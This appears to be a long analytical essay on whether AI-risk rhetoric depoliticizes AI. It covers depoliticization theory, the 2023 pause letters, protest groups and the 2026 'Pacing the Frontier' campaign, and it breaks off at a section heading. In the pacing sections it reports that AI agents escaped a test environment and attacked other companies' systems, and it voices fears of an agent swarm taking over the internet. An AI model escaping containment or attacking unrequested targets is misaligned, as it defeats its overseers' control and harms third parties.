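# Has the debate over AI risk made AI more political? The evidence since 2023

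## What depoliticization means, and why risk language is accused of it

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a subject of mass public debate after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Much of the debate among governments, companies, scientists and campaigners has been about risk, meaning what harm AI systems could do, how likely that harm is, and what should be done about it in advance. The harms range from biased hiring software to catastrophic risk, which is the danger of mass death or very large damage. In open letters in 2023, some of the field's best-known scientists also warned of human extinction.

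Some scholars distrust the language of AI risk. They argue that choices about AI are choices about power and money, and that risk language turns them into technical problems for specialists or misfortunes that nobody caused. Political scientists call this depoliticization. AI has meanwhile become a subject of protest marches, rival bills and campaign spending, above all in the United States, where most of the evidence comes from. This activity seems at odds with the charge but does not settle it, because people can argue a great deal about a subject and still have very little choice about it. Whether the charge holds depends largely on what "depoliticization" means.

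### How an issue leaves politics

To depoliticize an issue is to move it out of open public choice by delegating it, treating it as a private matter, or presenting it as having only one sensible answer. The concept developed in British political science to describe how ministers rid themselves of awkward decisions. In 2001, Peter Burnham described it as "placing at one remove the political character of decision-making", a phrase that later work still quotes, including *Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism*, a chapter on the theory of depoliticization.

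Matthew Flinders and Jim Buller, in *Depoliticisation* (2006), divide depoliticization into principles, tactics and tools. The principle is a government's decision that it would do better to govern some field indirectly. They identify three tactics for doing so. A minister can delegate decisions to an arm's-length body with a mandate, bind the government to a rule that leaves little discretion, or persuade the public that outside forces such as globalization have left no room for choice. The tool is the particular body, rule or story used, such as a regulator or a fixed exchange rate. These arrangements are still political, since somebody appoints the regulator and writes the mandate, but they make it harder for voters to hold a politician to account for the result.

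Colin Hay (2007) defines politics as "the realm of contingency and deliberation", where things could turn out otherwise and people discuss what should happen. He contrasts it with a realm of necessity, where events seem fated. He divides the political realm into private life, the public sphere of media and associations, and government. An issue becomes more political as it moves from necessity towards government, and less political as it moves back. People who questioned the Church's authority moved whole areas of life out of the realm of necessity, and legislators who debated whether parents may smack their children brought a private matter into government. The British government of the 1980s depoliticized state assets by selling them, and a policy that leaves environmental damage to shoppers' choices depoliticizes it by making a public matter private.

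Burnham, Flinders and Buller had all focused mainly on ministers. Matt Wood and Flinders (2014) wanted to include journalists, interest groups and ordinary conversation, and they recast Hay's downward moves as three forms of depoliticization, which Wood summarizes in *Rethinking Depoliticisation*. In the governmental form, ministers pass a decision to technocrats or to a public body outside their direct control. In the societal form, the people who shape public debate stop discussing the issue. In the discursive form, people talk about an issue as fate, or as a problem with only one possible answer.

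Central bank independence can illustrate all three kinds of depoliticization. In 1997 the British government gave the Bank of England the power to set interest rates to meet an inflation target that the Treasury chooses. This was governmental depoliticization, because a committee of officials and economists took over a decision that had belonged to the chancellor. Societal depoliticization follows if parties and newspapers then stop arguing about the rate, so that a higher mortgage payment becomes each household's own problem. Discursive depoliticization occurs when commentators describe a rate rise as something that the markets make unavoidable and that no sane person could oppose.

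One form of depoliticization can occur without the others. In a year of high inflation, newspapers may attack the committee daily while it goes on deciding alone. Wood cites fertility treatment and prostitution as fields where governments keep their distance but the public still argues intensely. His remarks on immigration are more relevant to AI. Immigration can be widely discussed and still be depoliticized in the discursive sense if the only policy under discussion is to limit it as far as possible.

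### Politicization, and four questions

Much of the research on politicization, the opposite process, concerns the European Union, whose treaties and budgets drew little public attention for decades and then a great deal. Pieter de Wilde, Anna Leupold and Henning Schmidtke (2016) divided politicization into three components: an issue becomes more visible, more people and organizations take part, and their opinions move further apart. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, apply these components to AI after ChatGPT and judge that all three are present. The press covered AI heavily, discussion spread beyond experts, and enthusiasts, people predicting catastrophe, and critics of both took opposing positions.

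These components can change independently. Experts may disagree bitterly out of public sight, and millions of people may worry about something without disagreeing over it. People can also divide over an issue without dividing by party. When they do divide by party, the result is partisan polarization, which is one possible form of politicization. Repoliticization, a still narrower term, means that something people had come to treat as technical, private or inevitable becomes a matter of open public choice again.

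Visibility, participation and division all measure how much conflict there is, but critics of risk language care most about what is being disputed. People in a country could argue loudly about AI and still leave every large decision to a few companies. A test for any episode in the politics of AI therefore needs a fourth question, which is what the conflict is about.

1. How visible did the issue become?
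2. Who joined the dispute?
3. Along what lines did they divide?
4. Which choices were open: only how to make AI safe, or also whether and how fast to build it, and who owns it and gains from it?

The last is the hardest to answer, because "open" has a weak sense and a strong one. A choice is open in the weak sense as soon as people demand it in public, but in the strong sense only when someone with the power to decide might go either way. A petition to halt AI development is enough to open, in the weak sense, the question of whether to build it. The question becomes open in the strong sense when a legislature debates a halt and nearly passes one.

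### Risk that no one in particular causes

By 2019 most writers on the dangers of AI sorted them into misuse and accidents. Misuse means somebody does harm with the technology, for example by faking a video or fitting explosives to a drone that finds its own target. In an accident, the system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus attention on the last step in the causal chain, the bad user or the faulty machine. They argued that this focus leads to a short list of remedies, namely guidelines for engineers, bans on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. They proposed adding a structural perspective. Structural risk is danger that arises from incentives, competition and institutions rather than from a single faulty system or malicious user.

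They tell the categories apart by imagining a change in one person's behavior, such as a less malicious criminal or a more patient engineer. If that change would have sharply reduced the danger, misuse or accident describes it well. If the danger would have stayed roughly the same, because the next person in the same position would have faced the same pressures, the source is structural.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the example of a fatal crash in early 2018 involving one of Uber's self-driving test vehicles. Commentators at first blamed weak vision software. Investigators then established that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, and that engineers had deliberately switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the vehicle look bad beside those of competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief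 executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe allow that more and better engineers might have helped, but the pressure came from career concerns within the firm and competition in the market, and regulation and liability law are the usual means of changing such pressures.

The technology can also change the structure. If AI made it easier to track a state's missiles and submarines, that state might doubt that it could strike back after an attack, and it might escalate early in a crisis. War could follow even if no AI system had failed and nobody had misused one.

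### The critique, step by step

Several writers criticize risk language, but they do not all object to the same thing. Their points make a stronger argument together than separately.

The accusation that risk language depoliticizes AI begins with responsibility. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues closely read 31 English-language texts about AI by technologists, investors, economists and journalists, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release. They classed 13 as enthusiastic, 10 as catastrophist, 5 as critical of both camps and 3 as mixed, and grouped the recurring ideas under four themes: what human beings are, who acts, how the economy works, and how time runs. On who acts, they found that the writers, especially the catastrophists, treat AI as an agent that develops itself and may escape human control. These writers describe people as stepping in later to regulate or contain AI, and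 hardly mention that people chose to build it. The article cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who assured the US Senate in May 2023 that government and industry together could manage the risks. It contrasts this way of talking with an example from the political theorist Lucia Rafanelli, in which a woman rejected by a sexist hiring system is subject to the power of the people who wrote the system and those who decided to use it.

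Appeals for regulation can have the same defect. In *Challenging the Cosmocracy of Certainty*, Braun and Zanotti (2026) argue that such appeals present AI as a single autonomous force when they name no particular actors and do not distinguish between kinds of AI. Structural explanations have a similar effect. If competition drives everybody, no single company's decision matters much, and any chief executive can use the excuse that a rival would have done the same.

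If nobody seems to be directing AI, its future looks fixed. Under the theme of time, Garibay-Petersen and colleagues describe a story, shared by enthusiasts and catastrophists, in which AI moves ever faster along one line towards salvation or ruin. Politics can then only react, because the technology itself appears to set the agenda. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines one text from each of three camps and finds the same determinism in all of them. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction, holds that disaster is all but certain without a worldwide ability to switch AI development off. In the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to accelerate AI, argues that only markets and technology can bring prosperity. In its research philosophy, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR),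 which criticises AI's present harms, expects AI to entrench existing inequality unless communities outside the industry take a share of the power over research.

This reading is only partly convincing. The claim that catastrophe will come unless governments stop it is conditional, and MIRI asks governments for about as large a decision as they could take. Oldenburg and Papyshev fairly call the choice binary, but it still leaves the outcome open. Their objection has more force against the idea that only one remedy deserves discussion, and in that form it applies to all three camps, including the critics of risk talk.

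Urgency also favors some decision-makers over others. A danger that is close, technical and enormous seems to require people who understand it and can act at once. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues object that parliaments and public deliberation are slow by design, and that emergencies concentrate power in whoever appears best able to respond. When the industry raises the alarm, the obvious candidates are the companies, perhaps alongside cooperative policymakers.

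They also argue that the alarm lacks a technical basis. The article's evidence for this consists largely of the failures of GPT-4, a 2023 model, and its contemporaries on arithmetic and on programming problems from outside their training data. Later systems have made much of that evidence out of date, so the critique now has to rely more on its political claim that even a real emergency leaves open who should act and to what end.

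Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, meaning extinction or a disaster of similar finality. They found estimates of dates and probabilities throughout. One paper puts the chance of human-level AI within the next few years at 5 percent; another suggests that agents built on language models could reduce the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05 percent. They argue that such figures imply a precision nobody has and turn the people who produce them into authorities on the future.

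Oldenburg and Papyshev see the same habit in law. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used a threshold of 10^26 computing operations to trigger regulation. They argue that this reduces governance to the technical containment of large models and pushes labor and economic harms aside. But the order also had sections on workers and civil rights, which weakens their example and shows that a technical threshold can coexist with other concerns.

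Last, much writing about AI, hopeful or fearful, ignores ownership and distribution and speaks of what the technology will do to "humanity". Garibay-Petersen and colleagues reply that AI affects people very differently. It threatens some jobs more than others, discriminates mainly against groups that are already marginal, and depends on menial labor in poor countries while the profits go largely to rich ones. People organize around such divisions. The researchers argue that an appeal to a humanity with shared interests denies that the divisions exist, and so minimizes conflict and makes it harder for the groups with most to lose to mobilize. On economics, they distinguish enthusiasts, who want free competition and dislike regulation, from catastrophists, who accept regulation but direct it at existential threats and away from questions such as who loses work.

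The best evidence for this step comes from the review of 81 papers. Bareis and colleagues checked which material, institutional and economic conditions each paper took into account, and almost none mentioned any. The papers mostly described AI as an independent agent whose abilities simply grow, with little about who owns the data centers, who pays for the chips or what regulators might do. Among the few exceptions, one author compared uncontrollable AI to a corporate market machine that he thought already existed and steered individuals in pursuit of a return on capital.

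Their search method limits what the finding can show. They searched two academic databases in September 2024 for phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI", obtained 233 results, and removed duplicates and papers not mainly about existential risk. These criteria would have excluded most articles about monopoly in cloud computing. They concede that critical voices seem to publish elsewhere. So the review shows that specialists in existential risk, writing in indexed journals, neglect ownership, but it doesn't show whether the wider public debate does too.

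### Extinction talk and structural language

Nearly all of this criticism targets talk of extinction and runaway machines. Structural risk is a different target, and in some respects an opposite one. Bareis and colleagues complain that the literature contains too little about structure. They recommend that researchers and regulators turn from the worst imaginable outcomes to the structural and social conditions in which AI is embedded, including infrastructure and the position of the largest technology companies. Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked for something similar in 2019. A critic of extinction talk may therefore support structural language, and evidence against one does not automatically count against the other.

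AI safety researchers disagreed on the online forum LessWrong about whether "accident" or "structural" does more to excuse those responsible for harm. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, complained that the term "accident risk" absolves people who research, develop and deploy AI when they should have known better. He preferred to talk about structural risk. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that the words had the opposite connotations to him. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, he argued, while "structural" sounds more like a statement that "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong".

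Krueger accepted this as a point about rhetoric, but still thought "structural risk" often described reality better. He warned that if people avoided the phrase, others would conclude that developers need only be more careful, and would miss the incentives that push them towards less caution. Another commenter said that the line between accident and negligence is always somewhat political, and that readers would recognize a change of vocabulary as an attempt to shift responsibility onto particular organizations.

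The exchange is evidence only of how a word sounded to a few specialists, but it does identify the central difficulty. A structural account can be true, and can point to remedies that people would miss if they only assigned blame, yet it also makes each participant look less at fault. In the Uber case, the market pressure was real, but identifiable people also turned off the brake.

The charge of depoliticization applies only partly to the advocates of structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call safety a political challenge as well as a technical one. Their list of possible structural harms includes monopoly, the replacement of workers and the erosion of privacy, so they consider ownership and distribution from the start, and they ask for collective norms and institutions at home and between states. They also treat the outcome as open, citing the Montreal Protocol and the Anti-Ballistic Missile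 Treaty as cases in which rival states held off the dangers of a new technology, at least for a time. But the charge does apply to the role they give experts, because when they say who should join the discussion of AI policy, they name social scientists and historians and leave out unions, voters and the people whom AI systems sort and score.

Krueger's comments are mixed in the same way. He wrote that society could coordinate to forgo dangerous AI indefinitely, which makes whether to build it an open question. When a reader wanted to keep a separate category for people who put well-functioning AI to unsavory uses, he agreed in part but advised focusing on human extinction, since the other topic "easily becomes too political, making coordination harder". In this one case, someone who fears AI deliberately sets aside a distributive question to get agreement, and he states the motive that critics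 otherwise infer from texts.

The tension between explaining a problem by structure and assigning blame for it is older than AI. *Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism* criticizes Hay for tracing depoliticization to the perceptions of voters, journalists and politicians while leaving out the liberal ideology that makes markets look natural. The criticism has some merit, but accepting it makes it harder to say who did the depoliticizing. Oldenburg and Papyshev make a related criticism of critical scholars of AI, some of whom describe harm as so deeply embedded that reform seems futile. Structural explanations can therefore make people seem less responsible, whichever side uses them. Whether they do depends largely on whether the writer also names the people who keep the structure in place and those who could change it.

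### What would follow if the critique described effects

Part of the critique is about what texts contain, which careful reading can settle, and the rest is about how texts affect people. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues write that appeals to humanity hamper political organization and that urgency restricts democratic action. These are claims about cause and effect, and they support them with an interpretation of 31 texts that they selected themselves. They did not study an audience or follow a campaign. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers, and they leave the question to future interviews.

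If the critique is read as a claim about effects, it can be tested against events. If it is correct, the spread of arguments about risk would make conflict over AI milder. The participants would be scientists, company heads and officials, while workers, churches, parents and local campaigners would stay out or be ignored. Any disagreement would be over forecasts and technical standards, and much less over interests. Debate would come to focus on how to make AI safe, with less attention to whether to build it and who profits.

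The phrase "than it would otherwise have been" makes the critique hard to prove or disprove. People may fight over AI because it affects jobs, schools and electricity bills, even if arguments about risk have no effect or dampen the fight. A loud dispute therefore contradicts the critique only if arguments about risk helped to start it or the people in it used them. The absence of a dispute does not prove the critique either when an issue is new and most people have not yet heard of it.

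A more modest version of the critique is closer to what Garibay-Petersen and colleagues conclude, which is that talk about AI both politicizes the technology and halts political engagement with it. Visible conflict is compatible with this version, and a defender can add that a quarrel between parties is not yet a real choice. But the claim risks becoming untestable, because public silence and public conflict would both count in its favor. Its defenders can keep it testable by saying in advance which choices would count as real, and they can use the fourth question to do so. If this version is right, we would expect attention, participation and division to grow, while officials whom voters can remove gain no more say over whether to build AI and who should own it.

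## The campaign to pause AI development

The campaign to pause AI is the earliest of the six cases, and the one in which people argued most directly from catastrophic risk. It became public with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to include every major developer and to be verifiable by outsiders. If the companies did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

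### The letters of 2023

Several questions in the letter were openly political. The signatories asked whether people should automate away all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", and whether to risk losing control of civilization. They added that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", a plain demand to return them to politics. Their plan for the six months was more conventional and gave voters and unions no stated role. Laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit them. Developers would meanwhile help policymakers set up regulators, track large pools of computing power, establish liability for harm and prepare for economic and political disruption.

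The institute explained itself nine days later in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The pause concerned only the few companies able to train such models, and a threshold of computing power could define it. The institute suspected that these companies would themselves welcome a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue. This was already an argument about structural risk. The institute cited as a precedent the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists and government experts prohibited some experiments with recombinant DNA and wrote rules for others. Asilomar is a famous example of a profession regulating itself, so it fits poorly with the complaint about unelected leaders.

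The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several organizations concerned with AI. The other signatories first saw it when asked to sign. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and by 5 May the institute counted 27,565. Pranksters added false names after an early leak, and the institute said it had since removed these from the top of the list. The prominent signatories were mostly professors, company founders and non-profit directors.

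No major developer stopped training, and within months Musk had announced his own AI company, xAI. Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the institute had cited in support. The first work in the letter's notes is a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, co-written by Timnit Gebru, who later founded DAIR. Gebru and her co-authors publicly rejected the letter, arguing that AI is already causing harm and that this harm results from the actions of particular people and companies. The institute replied to such objections that it also cared about discrimination, labor and the concentration of economic power, and that nobody had to choose between the two sets of problems.

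In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence version of the warning. As Bareis and colleagues recount, it urged world leaders to make the risk of extinction from AI a priority comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, and so did Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Signing committed them to very little, since the statement did not call for a pause, a regulator or a deadline. It fits the depoliticization critique much better than the March letter does, because a chief executive could agree that the danger was enormous without accepting any change in who made decisions about AI. The warning also reached governments quickly, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated it to the European Parliament that September.

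### Protest groups and the call for a ban

A small protest movement took up the demand the companies had ignored. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in the spring of 2023. The group wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general-purpose systems until developers know how to make them safe and the public has democratic control over them. It keeps to lawful methods such as demonstrations, leaflets and letters to legislators. A handful of people attended its first protest, outside Microsoft's office in Brussels in May 2023. One of its largest protests up to that time took place in June 2025, when about 60 people gathered outside the London office of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to accuse the company of breaking its safety promises.

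Stop AI, a group that activists in the San Francisco Bay Area started in 2024, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Its members practice nonviolent civil disobedience. They have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them. The defendants welcomed a trial because they wanted a jury to hear about the danger of extinction. They hoped to argue necessity, a defense that excuses a minor offense committed to prevent a greater harm. In November 2025, an investigator for the public defender walked onstage during a talk in San Francisco by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and served him with a subpoena.

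That September a Stop AI activist had begun a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office, and two others followed outside Google DeepMind in London. One of the London strikers accepted that no company would stop alone, and asked the laboratory's head, Demis Hassabis, to say that he would stop releasing new models if the other large companies did the same.

These groups broadened the kinds of participation in the AI debate more than they increased the number of participants. Their protests drew dozens of people, few by the standards of the climate or anti-nuclear movements, and protests of that size can't explain much by themselves. But the protesters asked whether anyone should build the technology, and they put that question to legislators and jurors as well as engineers.

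In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that such systems could be built safely, so public consent would be required even if every expert was satisfied. Disagreement over the campaign did not yet follow party lines. The more than 100,000 people who eventually signed included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who served as national security adviser to President Obama.

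### From a pause to pacing

The largest petition of 2026 came from employees of the leading AI companies. They published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had broken out of a test environment and into other companies' systems. The statement had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). A copy of the list saved that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, contains 867 names and 267 anonymous entries, which are nearly a quarter of the total.

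The signatories warned that their employers might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. So they asked the US government to support work with other countries on the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately slow the whole field, but they did not ask for the slowdown itself. Some coverage blurred this difference, including CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) more accurately described tools for slowing development if that ever became necessary.

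Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reproduced the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, along with a count of signatories by company. By the evening of the first day, 546 people at Anthropic had signed, or 9.8 percent of its staff listed on LinkedIn, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and DeepMind. Senior people signed at a higher rate, among them Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Almost nobody at Musk's company signed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, although OpenAI said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future".

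Both had already raised the idea of coordinated slowing, so their endorsement was less surprising than it looked. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* describes a post in which Altman and Pachocki proposed an international body that could slow development when necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by refusing to cooperate even though all of them would do better if everyone cooperated. A petition to government is a reasonable response to that problem. It also lets signatories continue their work, since the argument implies that one engineer or company would achieve nothing by holding back alone.

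People who wanted different things supported the statement's wording. In comments that thezvi collected, one OpenAI employee opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause, while another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". Their colleague Jason Wolfe argued that democratic processes should set the pace, and that they could not do so unless companies told the public much more about their training runs and internal use of AI. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement understated the danger. He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, officials would close it, and nobody would open a joint statement by saying how much it might improve the commute.

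Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) went further than the petition. In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that companies should begin to slow the growth of AI's capabilities because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because in the July incident a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

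Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would first give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, so they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law restricts such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

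He wrote that the pause campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn so much from current models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is a serious objection to the first letter, though it does not answer campaigners who wanted time for legislation as well as research. His objection also makes it hard to credit the campaigners with his change of mind, which he attributes to acceleration and the incident.

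Other company heads replied within days. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman agreed and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Musk also endorsed the essay, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back what they had developed. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man accepted the whole plan. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis was also supportive. President Trump, however, rejected a slowdown, and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold China back.

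By November the proposals had become more specific. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* describes Pachocki's suggestion that companies agree not to cross common thresholds until researchers can monitor AI better. He would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but he did not say where to set the first one or when it should apply. In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training run for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research runs continued.

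### Who would set the pace

Between 2023 and 2026, the central demand changed from a halt, which governments would impose if necessary, to a pace of development that companies and states would manage together. The later demand was more modest and had more powerful supporters.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the question was never only whether to build AI but also how, and that stopping or pausing would be "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build it first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes it can be built safely. On the fourth question set out earlier, then, he is open to debate about how fast to build AI but not about whether to build it. He also rejects the view of AI as a gamble with fixed odds, insisting that the size of the danger depends on what developers and governments choose to do.

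The tools he and Pachocki favor resemble those described in the older literature on depoliticization. Embedded evaluators are like an arm's-length body to which a minister delegates decisions, and a limit defined by perplexity is like a fixed rule. Few voters could judge whether such a limit was too high. An industry agreement of this kind could leave the speed of AI development to specialists, much as governments often leave interest rates to central banks.

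The comparison fails in one important respect, however, because a minister who gives up control of interest rates takes a decision out of government, whereas the speed of AI development was never a government decision. A few companies chose it privately for commercial reasons. In Hay's terms, outside inspection and public argument make such a decision more political, even when the inspectors are experts, and laws would make it more political still. In his second essay, Amodei asks for federal legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. UA.News adds that a regulator could forbid the release of a model that proved too dangerous.

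It matters a great deal whether companies or legislators write the rules. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's argument in September that laws take time and that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime. Altman likewise said that OpenAI would not wait for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down*). Impatience is understandable in people who expect trouble within a year, but it means that companies draft the first version of the rules, and later versions tend to start from the first.

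Early experience with voluntary commitments is mixed. In December, Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were letting evaluators in but had not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. He also pressed Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. The answer would clarify which of two objections Amodei holds, since he runs them together. If his only objection is that a rival would carry on, a treaty could meet it, and countries could negotiate over whether to build. If he thinks the benefits justify building in any case, he owes the public an argument about who receives them.

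Ownership and distribution have nearly disappeared from the campaign. The first letter at least included a question about jobs and a proposal for institutions to cope with economic disruption. "Pacing the Frontier" contains nothing on either subject. Amodei mentions economic disruption among the risks and wants time for "public deliberations", but none of his five elements of legislation concerns who should own AI or share in its profits. Eleven days before the second essay, Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News. The companies now share a coherent goal, which is to slow the industry without changing who owns it.

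The campaign has reopened the question of how fast AI should be developed, and in practice as well as in debate, since a company with the power to decide has delayed a training run. But the company's managers made that decision, and citizens can still only demand a slower pace.

### Whether the public was listening

The strongest evidence that warnings of extinction did not stir the public comes from people who take the danger seriously. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied how to mobilize citizens behind policies to reduce AI risk, including catastrophic risk. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which commissioned much of the research, and the other two work for a campaign agency and a policy institute. They have no evident reason to belittle the risk of extinction, but they do have a professional interest in finding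 that the message needs changing.

Between August 2021 and September 2025, Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement, but even then they were very low. The British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November made little difference. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported that a 16-year-old Californian, Adam Raine, had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI suicide" then rose steeply, and those for regulation rose with them. A small second peak in searches for "AI extinction" was part of the same surge.

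These data are suggestive at best. Google reports searches on a relative scale, so a term with modest search volume looks flat when charted beside a far more popular one. Few people who worry about a danger search for that exact phrase. Trippenbach and colleagues call the data illustrative and recommend tracking donations and membership instead.

Their message test is more informative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, in a survey of 1,063 people in the United States. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything as important.

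| Theme | Result in the message test |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent across messages |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest; stronger among Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | More often chosen as least persuasive; strongest among people aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Low average, largely because of one unpopular message |
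| Existential risk | Lowest average score |

The paper's summary slightly overstates the last result by describing existential risk as the weakest theme in every demographic group. In the detailed findings, it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Because respondents had to choose between themes, one was bound to finish last, and a low rank doesn't show that a message has no effect. Weapons of mass destruction, also a catastrophic risk, did noticeably better, so existential risk may have ranked low less because of the scale of the harm than because people find it hard to picture.

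Trippenbach and colleagues offer a psychological explanation, arguing that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage more with dangers that affect their own lives. They acknowledge that they inferred this from research on other subjects and have no experiment on AI to confirm it.

Their focus groups complicate the advice to talk about jobs. Participants cared deeply about work but seldom connected it with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This is depoliticization in Hay's sense, the treatment of a public question as a private one, and it did not depend on talk of extinction. The finding counts against the idea that economic conflict would arise on its own if people stopped discussing extinction.

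For the same project, researchers surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, although 57 percent worried about its effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. The researchers then sorted respondents into 20 groups by their attitudes, looked for those most likely to join a campaign on AI, and recommended two. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" are educated, heavy users of AI who protest more than average and fear for their own jobs. "World Guardians" are somewhat older, wealthier and socially progressive, vote reliably and worry more about society than about themselves. The study does not show who has joined PauseAI or Stop AI, or why.

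The events of 2026 only partly contradict the paper. More than a thousand AI employees and the heads of the largest companies now endorse some form of slowdown, which would have seemed unlikely when Trippenbach and colleagues wrote. But these are specialists, and the paper already describes people in AI safety as unusually willing to think about extinction. Alberto, the commentator quoted above, believes that safety concerns went mainstream in September after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, but this is one industry observer's impression and is not based on any measurement.

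Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, and the timing favors this explanation. Three years of warnings persuaded no large company to slow down, but a real intrusion with named victims helped to change Amodei's mind within weeks. Before July 2026, most people could not have named an example of loss of control. If the lack of an example was the main obstacle to persuading people, the low score for existential risk in October 2025 may not last. Testing the same 18 messages on a similar sample today would be a cheap way to find out.

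## California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed it

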